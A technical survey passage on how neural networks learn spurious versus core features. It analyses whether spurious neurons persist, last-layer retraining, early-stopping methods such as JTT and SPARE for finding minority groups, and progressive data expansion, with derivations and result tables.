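This analysis relies on the strong assumptions that the two subnetworks exist from early in training and use separate neurons, that the two strategies have equal strength, and that the angle between each strategy and the network's update stays constant. The theorems' conditions on W_c and W_s must also hold at every step. The majority share doesn't appear in the payoffs, so the model can't predict how the delay depends on α.

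To test the prediction about batch size, Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with α = 0.9. The examples' gradients separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit after training with batches of 128. On new images with the same colour pattern, the full-batch network was 97.10% accurate and the other was 98.06% accurate. If 10% of those images had misleading colours, the networks must have classified at least about 71% and 81% of the misleading images correctly, so even the full-batch network had learned a good deal about digits.

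Mini-batch noise also can't be necessary for catching up when data are unlimited. The gradient in Lemma 3 has no batch noise, because it is averaged over the whole data distribution, and it still strengthens the core feature. The full-batch result is more plausible for a fixed training set, where a network can reach a low loss without the core feature by combining the spurious feature with memorised noise.

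## Does the network forget the spurious feature once it has learned the core feature?

When the spurious correlation is strong, the network usually keeps the spurious feature. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the core feature grew in neurons that were not dominated by the spurious feature, and the neurons dominated by it kept their weights. The spurious feature faded only when the majority share was low, around α = 0.6.

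### How the neurons divide

On Boolean data, each input entry belongs to a known feature, so we can sort neurons by their weights. Qiu and colleagues tracked individual neurons at α = 0.9, using parities of degrees 4 and 10 and staircases of degrees 7 and 14. Almost all spurious neurons stayed focused on the spurious entries throughout training, while core neurons gradually built up weight on the core entries. Neurons also divided this way in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations, and some stayed spurious even when the minority share was large. The division may depend on the learning rate, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that spurious neurons often change role when the rate is high.

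Image networks have no labelled input entries, so Qiu and colleagues used the output layer instead. They refitted it on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and each time counted the neurons with sizeable output weights. The last column below shows the overlap we would expect if the two sets were chosen at random from the 2,048 final neurons of a standard ResNet-50.

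| Dataset | Neurons used for core | Neurons used for spurious | Used for both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The small overlap that Qiu and colleagues take as evidence of two separate networks is no smaller than expected by chance. The counts show that a few neurons are enough to predict each feature, but not that training keeps the features separate.

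Removing the shared neurons only slightly reduced the correlation with the core feature, from 0.834 to 0.779 on Waterbirds, from 0.804 to 0.800 on Dominoes and from 0.814 to 0.792 on CelebA. Randomly initialised networks failed to learn the core feature on Waterbirds, so the network tested there had probably started from pretrained weights. Different neurons may therefore have represented birds and backgrounds before this training began.

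### Why a spurious neuron stays spurious

By Lemma 4 from the previous section, a neuron dominated by its spurious weights gets no average gradient on its core weights. Whether this holds depends on the form of the core feature. With G_maj and G_min as before and a fixed output weight, the average push on core weight j is proportional to

(G_maj + G_min)·E[f_c·x_j·1(active)] + (G_maj − G_min)·E[f_s·x_j·1(active)],

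where E is an average over uniformly random strings and 1(active) is 1 when the neuron is active. If the spurious entries alone decide whether the neuron is active, both terms average to zero for a core parity of at least two entries.

If the core feature were a single entry, f_c·x_j would always equal 1 and the neuron would keep learning it. The result also fails for staircases, because a staircase correlates with its own first entry. At degree 14 that correlation is about 0.21, so the gradient still moves a spurious neuron towards the core feature. Lemma 4 therefore doesn't explain why networks trained on staircases still divided into core and spurious neurons in the experiments.

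The lemma's condition has a gap, as we found earlier, because it allows spurious entries to cancel. Biases can fix this. In the construction behind Theorem 1, each spurious weight is about 1 and, for a parity of two entries, the biases are odd numbers. The absolute value of the spurious sum plus the bias is then never much below 1, so small core weights can't change whether the neuron is active.

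We can also estimate when a small network would have too few neurons left to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues construct a parity of degree k with k + 1 ReLU neurons, so a core parity of degree 10 would need 11 neurons that the network isn't using for the spurious feature. Other constructions may need fewer, so 11 is only a guide to the width at which learning would fail.

### Measuring what the network still represents

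Decoded correlation measures how well the hidden layer represents a feature, whether or not the output uses it. After each epoch, Qiu and colleagues recorded the hidden activations on up to 2,000 group-balanced examples and fitted a logistic regression to predict either f_c or f_s from those activations. They then tested the regression on an equal number of new group-balanced examples. The decoded correlation is twice the test accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

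With parities of degrees 4 and 10 and a high α, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature. The total weight on the spurious neurons also stayed high in both layers, even when the loss included a penalty on large weights. At α near 0.6, both measures fell as the core feature grew. Qiu and colleagues call this decline in-distribution forgetting because the training data never changed, whereas catastrophic forgetting happens when a network moves on to different data.

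Decoded correlation is less informative for very simple features. A regression can recover a single input entry from almost any hidden layer that is wide enough, even an untrained one. So a high decoded correlation for a colour or a single bit doesn't prove that the network learned the feature and kept it. This matters less for a parity of degree 4, which is much harder to recover from random neurons.

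### How much of the spurious feature the loss favours keeping

Qiu and colleagues also explain the persistence through the loss. They assume that the network is the sum of a spurious part and a core part, which contribute S and C to the margin as before. The average loss is

L = α·log(1 + e^(−(C+S))) + (1 − α)·log(1 + e^(−(C−S))).

For a fixed C, the best S is the point where the two groups push equally hard:

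α/(1 + e^(C+S)) = (1 − α)/(1 + e^(C−S)).

Writing u = e^S and k = e^C turns this into a quadratic equation,

(1 − α)k·u² − (2α − 1)·u − αk = 0,

whose positive solution is

u = [(2α − 1) + √((2α − 1)² + 4α(1 − α)k²)] / (2(1 − α)k).

When C = 0, the square root equals 1, so S = log(α/(1 − α)), which is the ceiling from the previous section. When C is very large, the k² term dominates and u approaches √(α/(1 − α)), so S approaches half the ceiling, as we found earlier.

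| Majority share α | Best S at C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 | Limit for large C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

The limit of zero that Qiu and colleagues give doesn't hold even if C is infinite. Every finite S then gives zero loss, so minimizing the loss no longer determines S.

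They also computed the best S numerically and suggest C = 15 as a practical upper limit. At α = 0.9 and C = 15, the formula gives 1.10, so an accurate plot should level off at that value. That fits the paper's conclusion that the spurious weights settle at significant values when α is high.

The network may not reach even this lower value of S. Once C is large, almost every example has a small loss, so S has little effect on it. At C = 15 and α = 0.9, setting S to 0 instead of 1.10 raises the average loss by only about 0.0000001. If C grows quickly, S could therefore stay well above its best value because the gradient is too weak to reduce it.

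The calculation doesn't explain why the spurious feature faded at α = 0.6. The best S falls by half at every α, and halving a signal should hardly affect a regression that can rescale it. Qiu and colleagues report that changing the regression's settings made little difference, so a weak signal alone is probably not the reason. More likely, a low α keeps the spurious weights small, so the protection in Lemma 4 no longer applies to those neurons and they can learn the core feature instead. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

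The result also depends on whether the core feature always matches the label. In the earlier linear model with two noisy features, S settled at the full ceiling because the spurious feature supplied evidence that the core feature lacked. If annotators instead flip some labels at random, regardless of the background, the best final S is zero, because the background adds no information about the recorded label once the bird is known. The best final S could therefore differ greatly between two datasets with the same α and the same core reliability.

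### How last-layer retraining removes the spurious feature

If separate neurons carry the two features, we can reduce the network's reliance on the spurious one by refitting only the last layer on a balanced dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version of this method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The initial training needs no group labels, and the balanced dataset is typically much smaller than the training set.

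On balanced data α is 1/2, and the equation above gives S = 0 for every C. The new output layer therefore gains nothing from the spurious neurons and can set their weights near zero. Qiu and colleagues compared the average output weights of core and spurious neurons before and after refitting:

| Output layer | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
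| Before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After balanced refitting, the ratio of core to spurious weights rose from 1.6 to about 57 for parities and from 1.8 to about 17 for staircases. The new ratios are rough because the spurious weights are rounded to 0.01, but the increase is clear in both cases.

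Even refitting on the original data made the network more robust when Qiu and colleagues added a heavy penalty on the output weights. The two-group loss doesn't predict this, since α is unchanged. The penalty may favour core neurons because they reduce the loss more for the same amount of weight.

A small amount of balanced data brought most of the benefit. The formula may explain this, because with a large C, the best S falls by 1.2 when α drops from 0.99 to 0.9, but by only 0.2 when α drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Refitting helped most early in training, when the core feature was present in the hidden layer but still had too little weight in the output.

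*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare training methods on several image and text problems. After refitting, features from ordinary training were about as good as features from methods designed to protect the worst group. Architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality. This suggests that poor worst-group accuracy often comes from how the output layer weights the features, at least in networks that start with good features.

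### When refitting is not enough

Last-layer retraining can't recover a core feature that the hidden layer never learned. In Qiu and colleagues' hardest staircase task, retraining raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62, which closed about 30% of the gap to a network trained on balanced data from the start. In the cats-and-dogs version of Dominoes, it raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.55 and closed just over half the gap.

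Du (2023) tested a more extreme case in *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the network had to name the object in the photograph. The digit 1 always came with an automobile or a cat, and the digit 2 always came with a dog or a truck. On new images without this pairing, a ResNet-18 was 49.24% accurate. DFR raised this to 68.12%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%.

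Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost some core information. Alternatively, the network may never have learned it. During training, the digit narrowed the answer to two classes, and the network only had to tell a vehicle from an animal. Even before refitting, it chose the right category for 96.83% of test images. It had little reason to learn the difference between a cat and a dog, because the digit always distinguished them. This fits the slowdown factor 4α(1 − α), which is zero when the spurious feature is always right.

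There is also evidence that some information is lost before it reaches the output. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) refits a classifier on selected features from all layers and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. In such networks, looking only at the last hidden layer underestimates what the network as a whole has learned.

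*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) challenges the idea that separate neurons carry the two features. It reports that in convolutional networks, the same channel often responds to both the core and the spurious feature, but at different places in the image. The network then averages each channel over the whole image, which mixes the two responses into one number. DFR can only raise or lower that number, so it can't reliably keep the core part and remove the spurious part. The paper proposes an attention mechanism that weights image locations before averaging.

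This is compatible with the small overlap that Qiu and colleagues counted. A channel can respond to both features and still get a large output weight for only one of them, for example because another channel predicts the second feature better. The convolutional result also fits Deng and colleagues' model, where each neuron applies the same weights to every patch and could align with both features. However, Dominoes places the two features in separate halves of the image, and separating them by location may be harder when a bird covers part of its background.

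### A linear classifier that appears to forget

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bias in Motion*. They study a linear classifier with a single weight vector w, trained on fresh examples with squared loss, and solve its training dynamics exactly in the limit of many input dimensions. The examples form two clusters, centred on opposite points along a direction v. One fixed vector, the teacher, determines the labels in both clusters. The spurious feature is the cluster an example belongs to, which predicts its label 90% of the time because the teacher points slightly towards v.

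The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with v and later turns towards the teacher. The two timescales are

1/(η(V + Δ)) and 1/(ηΔ),

where V measures the squared distance of the cluster centres from the origin and Δ is the variance within each cluster. Jain and colleagues' main example has V = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. With time measured as the number of examples divided by the input dimension, the timescales are about 0.12 and 20, so the classifier learns the teacher about 160 times more slowly than the cluster.

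The classifier keeps its spurious component after learning the core feature, but that component becomes a smaller share of its weights. Jain and colleagues describe the alignment with v as transient, but they measure it by the cosine of the angle between w and v, which falls from nearly 1 to roughly 0.18 because w grows in the teacher's direction. Their solution for the inner product of w and v contains only one exponential, so starting from small weights, the inner product rises to a plateau and stays there. From their update equations, we can calculate that the plateau is about 0.80 in the main example (after dividing by the input dimension).

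A two-layer network could also appear to forget the spurious feature by this measure. If core neurons grow while spurious neurons stay the same, the spurious share of the total weight falls, but a regression can still decode the spurious feature accurately.

Other differences between the models matter too. A linear classifier has only one weight vector, so it can't assign the features to separate neurons. Squared loss keeps moving the weights towards a fixed optimum, whereas the gradient of logistic loss nearly vanishes once the margins are large. The teacher also has a cosine of about 0.10 with the cluster direction v, so v is not purely spurious, and a perfect classifier would keep that much alignment with it.

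Jain and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on rotated digits and photographs, and the network's preference between two subpopulations changed during training, as their theory predicts. They tracked losses and accuracies for each group, so we can't tell from these experiments whether individual hidden neurons kept a spurious feature.

### Whether the two groups of neurons must stay separate

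No theorem establishes that spurious and core neurons stay separate throughout training. Qiu and colleagues assume it in their persistence calculation and say that proving it would be particularly difficult. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed the separation only in simulations.

Lemma 4 partly extends to core neurons. If the core entries alone determine whether a neuron is active, and the spurious parity has at least two entries, the same averaging gives no push on the neuron's spurious weights. With a single spurious entry, as in the XOR model, the push is proportional to G_maj − G_min, which is zero when S is at its best value. In that model, the core entries can also cancel, so that the spurious entry determines whether the neuron is active. If the other weights are negligible, the average push then shrinks the neuron's spurious weight towards zero.

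These calculations suggest that once neurons have divided between the core and spurious features, they stay divided, at least when both features are parities. They don't explain how neurons that start with random weights reach that state. They also leave out mini-batch noise, which could move weights even when the average gradient is zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest studying networks in the limit of infinite width, where one can track the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron separately.

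Such a proof would still assume that the two features use different parts of the input. Qiu and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in text datasets such as CivilComments and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Removing a negative word from a sentence can both remove the spurious cue and change the correct label.

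## Can a model stopped early reveal which examples break the spurious correlation?

Last-layer retraining usually needs group-balanced data, so someone has to label the background of each image as well as the bird. Early training may offer a way to find the minority group without background labels. If a network learns the spurious feature first, then for a while it predicts *a* for almost every example, so its errors are the examples with a = −y. We could stop training then and give the misclassified examples more weight in a second round.

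Whether a model stopped early can reveal these examples depends mostly on whether there is a period in training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not the core one. Such a period exists for parities of very different degrees, but may not when the network learns both features together.

### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies, which they call the error set. They then train a second network on data containing several copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example. They choose the stopping time and number of copies that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

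Just Train Twice (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss but needs a group label for every training example, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. On average across four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

But the error set also contains many majority-group examples. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, and we estimate from this that landbirds on water made up about another quarter. More than half of the error set were therefore waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority group. The early network probably missed many of them because of the class imbalance discussed earlier.

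When Liu and colleagues removed these majority images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so JTT seems to correct class imbalance as well as the spurious correlation. Replacing each image in the full error set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86%).

### Measuring how well the errors match the minority group

If A is the set of examples that a method assigns to the minority group and B is the true minority group, the Jaccard score is

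|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 1 if the sets match exactly and 0 if they share no examples. Qiu and colleagues also use a containment score, |A ∩ B|/|A|, the fraction of the selected examples that belong to the minority.

For JTT, the Jaccard score depends on the early network's error rates on the two groups, e_maj and e_min:

J = (1 − α)·e_min / [(1 − α) + α·e_maj].

Majority errors are costly because the majority is so large, as these values at α = 0.9 show:

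| What the early network has learned | Majority error | Minority error | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guesses) | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| A rule that matches the spurious feature 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 0.47 |
| The exact spurious feature | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The spurious feature, plus enough of the core feature to correct half the minority errors | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

If the network has learned nothing about the core feature, its predictions must match the spurious feature on more than 1/(2 − α) of examples to score above 0.5. This threshold is about 91% at α = 0.9 and 95% at α = 0.95.

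By the same formula, JTT's error set on Waterbirds scores only about 0.3, yet JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. A low score is a warning sign, but we also need to check worst-group accuracy after retraining.

### Why the outputs separate early

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network's outputs can separate the two groups early in training. Each input is the sum of a core vector for its class, a spurious vector and Gaussian noise. The core and spurious vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The network has two fully connected layers, both trained by gradient descent on squared loss. The theorem requires the network's width and the number of examples to be somewhat larger than the input dimension d.

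The proof builds on a 2020 result by Hu and colleagues that such a network initially behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs. In a linear model, the first steps move the weights along the average of y·x. A feature's strength enters once through this average and again when the network multiplies the weights by the input. If the classes are balanced and have the same majority share, the contributions to the margin after t steps are approximately

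C = kβ_c²·t and S = kβ_s²(2α − 1)·t,

where k combines the step size, d and the average slope of the activation. The majority margin is C + S and the minority margin is C − S, as before, so the groups differ by 2S.

This gap doesn't depend on the strength of the core feature. Suppose both features have strength 1 and α = 0.9. The majority margin is then nine times the minority margin (a ratio of 1.8 to 0.2). The network classifies both groups correctly, so JTT would find no errors, but clustering the outputs could still separate the groups.

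The noise has to be small enough for this to work. Yang and colleagues show that nearly all examples fall on the correct side if the difference in group sizes, scaled by β_s², is larger than the noise. Both terms grow in proportion to t, so training longer during this first phase doesn't make the groups easier to separate.

A second theorem covers the time when the linear approximation has converged. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, R = σ/β, where σ is the size of the noise in that feature. If the classes are balanced and the minority share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about

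√2·R_s/R_c.

When the spurious feature's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the core feature's (R_s/R_c = 0.1), the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output, whose target is ±1. Once R_s/R_c exceeds 0.71, the limit is above 1 and rules out very little. The reasoning resembles Ye and colleagues' result for two noisy features, in which squared loss gives more weight to the less noisy one. Strength and majority share determine how fast each feature is learned early in training, but noise determines which feature the linear model relies on when it converges.

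As LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, this analysis uses squared loss and a linearisation similar to the neural tangent kernel. It can only describe features that a linear model can detect. In their XOR model, these include the spurious entry but not the core feature. When the features are parities of degree 4 and 10, a linear model detects neither, so the theorem doesn't explain why early errors identify the minority group in that case.

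### Clustering the outputs with SPARE

Yang and colleagues base a method called SPARE (SePArate early and REsample) on the first theorem. After the first epoch or two, they cluster the network's outputs within each class. They then train on batches drawn more often from small clusters and less often from large ones, which leaves the size of the dataset unchanged.

On Waterbirds, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, while JTT reached 83.1% in the same comparison. Only part of this gain came from finding better groups. When Yang and colleagues applied JTT's upsampling to SPARE's groups, accuracy was 86.2%, so SPARE's sampling method accounted for the other 5.4 points.

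SPARE does not need group labels for the training data, but on these benchmarks Yang and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the stopping epoch. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they used no such labels and instead inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The clusters at epoch 8 showed that the network associated green leaves with insects. SPARE then raised accuracy on the minority group of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. The network started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the early separation here.

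### When the network learns both features together

Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and SPARE on their Boolean data, pausing training after every epoch to see which examples each method would select. With parities at α = 0.9, the model's correlation with the spurious feature rose sharply early in training, and both methods identified the minority group.

Results were different for staircases, which a network can learn one term at a time. On the hard staircase task from earlier (degrees 10 and 14, α = 0.9), the best Jaccard score at any epoch stayed below 0.5, as it did on the harder, cats-and-dogs version of Dominoes.

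The network starts learning both features at almost the same speed because the first entries of the two staircases have similar correlations with the label. The first core entry has a correlation of about 0.21 with the core staircase, and therefore with the label. The first spurious entry has a correlation of about 0.25 with the spurious staircase, and multiplying by 2α − 1 gives about 0.20 with the label, ignoring the slight imbalance of even-degree staircases. Even a network that learned only the first spurious entry would match the full spurious staircase on just 62% of strings, for a Jaccard score of about 0.14.

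Retraining confirmed that the inferred groups were not useful. Qiu and colleagues took the best groups from any epoch and upsampled them, but worst-group accuracy was only 42% on the staircase task and 53% on Dominoes, close to random guessing. They also report core correlations after several kinds of debiasing:

| Task | Ordinary training | After debiasing with inferred groups | After last-layer retraining on balanced data |
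|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 0.56 | −0.31 to 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Hard Dominoes | 0.38 | −0.22 to 0.15 | 0.55 |

Debiased networks did worse than networks given ordinary training. Reliance on the spurious feature alone can't explain the negative core correlations, because it would give a core correlation of zero on balanced data. The model stopped early may have misclassified many strings whose first core terms suggest the wrong label. Giving these strings extra weight could teach the network to associate those terms with the opposite label.

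Despite this failure, minority examples tended to have higher early losses than others, but without group labels it is hard to decide how many high-loss examples to select. Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide this problem because their spurious features are much simpler than their core features.

### Stopping too early or too late

LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR analysis gives a lower limit on the stopping time. The spurious weights start small and random, and need about log(log d)/η steps to dominate the network. Before then, the network's errors may have little to do with the minority group. The early growth rate is proportional to 2α − 1, so we expect this to take about four times as long at α = 0.6 as at α = 0.9. Yang and colleagues' formulas have no such minimum because the output starts at zero, so the spurious feature doesn't first have to outweigh random initial predictions.

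Stopping too late causes a different problem, because the network begins to classify the minority correctly, either by learning the core feature or by memorising individual examples. When Liu and colleagues varied JTT's stopping time on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower before and after. The right stopping time depends on the training set-up, since SPARE separated the groups on the same dataset after two epochs.

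Updating the error set during the second round can also lower worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set from the second network's errors every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%; when they did so every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%. As the second network learns to classify minority examples correctly, its errors include fewer of them.

When a dataset has several spurious features, the stopping time can also affect which one the method corrects. UrbanCars has two, the background and an object beside the car. When Yang and colleagues stopped JTT's first network after one epoch, the final network's accuracy fell by 8.1 points on images with a misleading background and 13.3 points on images with a misleading object. After two epochs, the drops were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. With SPARE, they were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

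### Why one score can't measure both features

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026) studies early losses under lazy training. Its Theorem 1 assumes

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Under this condition, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example during an initial period. The loss at margin zero is log 2, so majority losses are below log 2 and minority losses are above it. The theorem averages over random initial weights and doesn't give the length of the period, so we can't use it to decide when to stop a particular network. The paper also leaves the definition of strength open. If β is the square of a feature's size, the condition matches the one that Yang and colleagues' formulas give for a negative minority margin.

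The same result creates a problem for methods that rank examples by difficulty. Many of these scores increase with the loss, which depends on C + S for a majority example and C − S for a minority one. You can't recover both C and S from a single score, so an ordinary bird on an unusual background may get a higher difficulty score than an unusual bird on an ordinary background. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the outputs for backgrounds alone converged much faster than those for birds alone, so the background affects the loss throughout training.

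The paper's remedy uses two networks and gives each example two scores. The first network puts extra weight on low-loss examples to strengthen its reliance on the spurious feature. The second trains with the frozen first network's log-probabilities added to its own outputs. When the first network assigns high probability to the correct label, the second has little left to learn, so training concentrates on examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. The two scores are the example's losses under each network, summed over training, and each measures the difficulty of one feature.

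Using these scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds training images, or about 480, improved an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The full training set has roughly 240 minority images, so even a rough selection could make the groups much more balanced. This result alone therefore can't show how much the separate difficulty scores contribute. The method also relies on the first network learning mainly the spurious feature, so we expect it to struggle with the hard staircase task too.

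### When the method should work

The earlier estimate of the core feature's delay gives a rough idea of how long the useful period lasts. If the network learns the spurious feature at step T_s and would learn the core feature at step T on balanced data, the period lasts about

(T − T_s)/(4α(1 − α))

steps. With T = 1,000 and T_s = 100, that is about 940 steps at α = 0.6 and 4,700 at α = 0.95. If the spurious feature is almost as complex as the core feature, so that T_s = 900, the period at α = 0.95 shrinks to about 530 steps. These figures assume fresh data and a core feature that the network learns all at once, like a parity. Memorisation can end the period sooner, and with staircases there may be no such period at all.

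The method should therefore work best when the spurious feature is much simpler than the core feature and α is high, but not so high that errors on a small fraction of the majority outnumber the minority examples. At α = 0.99, even a network that matches the spurious feature on 99% of examples would have a Jaccard score just below 0.5.

The labels also need to be fairly clean. If 10% of labels are wrong regardless of background and α = 0.95, about two-thirds of the examples misclassified by a network that uses only the spurious feature would be mislabelled majority examples. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that JTT's accuracy fell sharply when they added label noise.

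Choosing the stopping time is difficult without any group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, it reached only 62.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, below the 72.6% of ordinary training tuned for the worst group. A small labelled set was enough to avoid this problem. JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

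## Which changes to training let the core feature grow sooner?

Upweighting examples that an early network gets wrong is one of the ways to change how fast the two features grow. In Deng and colleagues' cubic model, the network's alignment with each feature grows in proportion to the square of that alignment, at a rate set by ηβ_c³(G_maj + G_min) for the core feature and ηβ_s³(G_maj − G_min) for the spurious one.

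Balancing the groups makes G_maj and G_min equal at the start. Data augmentation changes how strong a feature is or how many examples contain it. Sharpness-aware minimisation changes the factors g_i that make up G_maj and G_min. The learning rate η and the optimiser determine the step taken for a given gradient. Theorems about training two-layer networks cover balancing, augmentation and a simplified form of Adam, but only the one on balancing includes a spurious feature.

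### Balancing the groups

Lemma 3.1 in Deng and colleagues' paper states that with α = 1/2, the gradient on the spurious feature is zero from the start of training. The proof treats every g_i as a constant of the same order, so the gradient contributions of two equally sized groups cancel. But values of the same order can still differ, and the contributions cancel exactly only if the average g_i is the same in both groups.

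Random initial weights make the spurious contribution S slightly different from zero, which gives the two groups slightly different margins. Leaving noise aside, we can expand g_i around margin zero and get

G_maj − G_min ≈ −S/4.

Since S is a sum of cubed alignments, it starts at order σ_0³. The spurious gradient is therefore of order σ_0⁵, while the core gradient is of order σ_0², so the lemma holds to leading order. The remainder is also harmless, because it has the opposite sign to S and so pushes S back towards zero.

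Balancing helps the core feature grow faster later in training. Without it, the core feature's growth rate is multiplied by 4α(1 − α) once the spurious feature reaches its ceiling. Avoiding this slowdown makes growth about five times as fast at α = 0.95. Balancing doesn't speed up the core feature at the start, because G_maj + G_min is 1/2 for any α.

Equal sampling also works only if the g_i stay similar. If each batch repeats the 56 waterbirds on land many times, the network may memorise them, which shrinks their g_i. G_min then falls below G_maj, and the spurious feature can grow even though the batches are balanced. Deng and colleagues give a similar explanation for why group DRO needs slow training. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 77.3% at 0.01, although the weight decay also differed between the runs.

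### Progressive data expansion

Deng and colleagues use the lemma to motivate progressive data expansion (PDE), which needs a group label for every training example:

1. Divide the training set into groups by y and a.
2. Draw as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 56 = 224 images.
3. Train on this balanced set with momentum for a fixed time, 140 passes on Waterbirds.
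4. Lower the learning rate, add a few of the remaining examples and train again. On Waterbirds, this means 10 new images every 10 passes, drawn as evenly from the groups as the remaining data allow.
5. Repeat step 4, and keep the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. "Balanced subset only" means training only on the 224 images or their equivalent.

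| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0% (97.1%) | 45.0% (94.8%) | 58.2% (92.2%) |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% (89.2%) | 86.1% (91.3%) | 64.7% (83.7%) |
| Group DRO | 86.7% (93.2%) | 86.3% (92.9%) | 69.4% (89.6%) |
| PDE | 90.3% (92.4%) | 91.0% (92.0%) | 71.5% (86.3%) |

PDE beat group DRO on all three datasets, though Liu and colleagues reported 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, higher than PDE's result. Last-layer retraining on balanced validation data also beat PDE on Waterbirds, with 92.9%.

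Most of PDE's improvement over ordinary training came from the balanced stage. After that stage alone, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds, 87.8% on CelebA and 67.7% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the network reached its best validation result after the equivalent of 8.9 passes through the full training set, on average. The balanced stage took about 6.5 of these, which left time for only four or five expansions, so the best network had typically trained on about 270 of the 4,795 images, with the groups still nearly balanced.

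The later gain may also come partly from the lower learning rate. When Deng and colleagues kept the rate at 0.01 during expansion, final worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, slightly below the 86.0% after the balanced stage. With a rate of 0.0001, it was 90.3%. Separating the two effects would require lowering the rate without adding images.

### Whether momentum explains the result

Deng and colleagues argue that after the balanced stage, momentum's running average of past gradients still points towards the core feature and so keeps strengthening it when new data arrive. They base this on Jelassi and Li's analysis of momentum, but they don't prove it for data with a spurious feature.

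They tested the idea on the synthetic data (α = 0.98) where ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of zero. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four versions of PDE.

| How the remaining data are added | Momentum kept | Momentum reset after the balanced stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| All at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |

Adding the data gradually changed the result by 19 to 25 points. Keeping the momentum instead of resetting it changed the result by 6.5 points when all the data arrived at once, but by only 0.5 points in the method that Deng and colleagues propose. Their appendix lists 94.3% for the full method instead of 93.0%, and this 1.3-point discrepancy is larger than the 0.5-point effect of resetting the momentum.

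The growth equations suggest a simpler explanation, based on two effects that don't require momentum. First, the balanced stage leaves the network with a large core alignment c_j, and the core feature grows in proportion to c_j². In the synthetic data, the spurious rate is 120 times the core rate, so the core alignment grows faster than the spurious one once it is about 11 times as large (the square root of 120). Second, a network that has learned the core feature classifies most new examples correctly, which shrinks their g_i and leaves little gradient for the spurious feature.

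Gradual expansion helps because it raises α slowly. The balanced synthetic set should contain about 400 examples, so adding 400 majority examples would raise α to 0.75, whereas adding everything at once raises it to 0.98.

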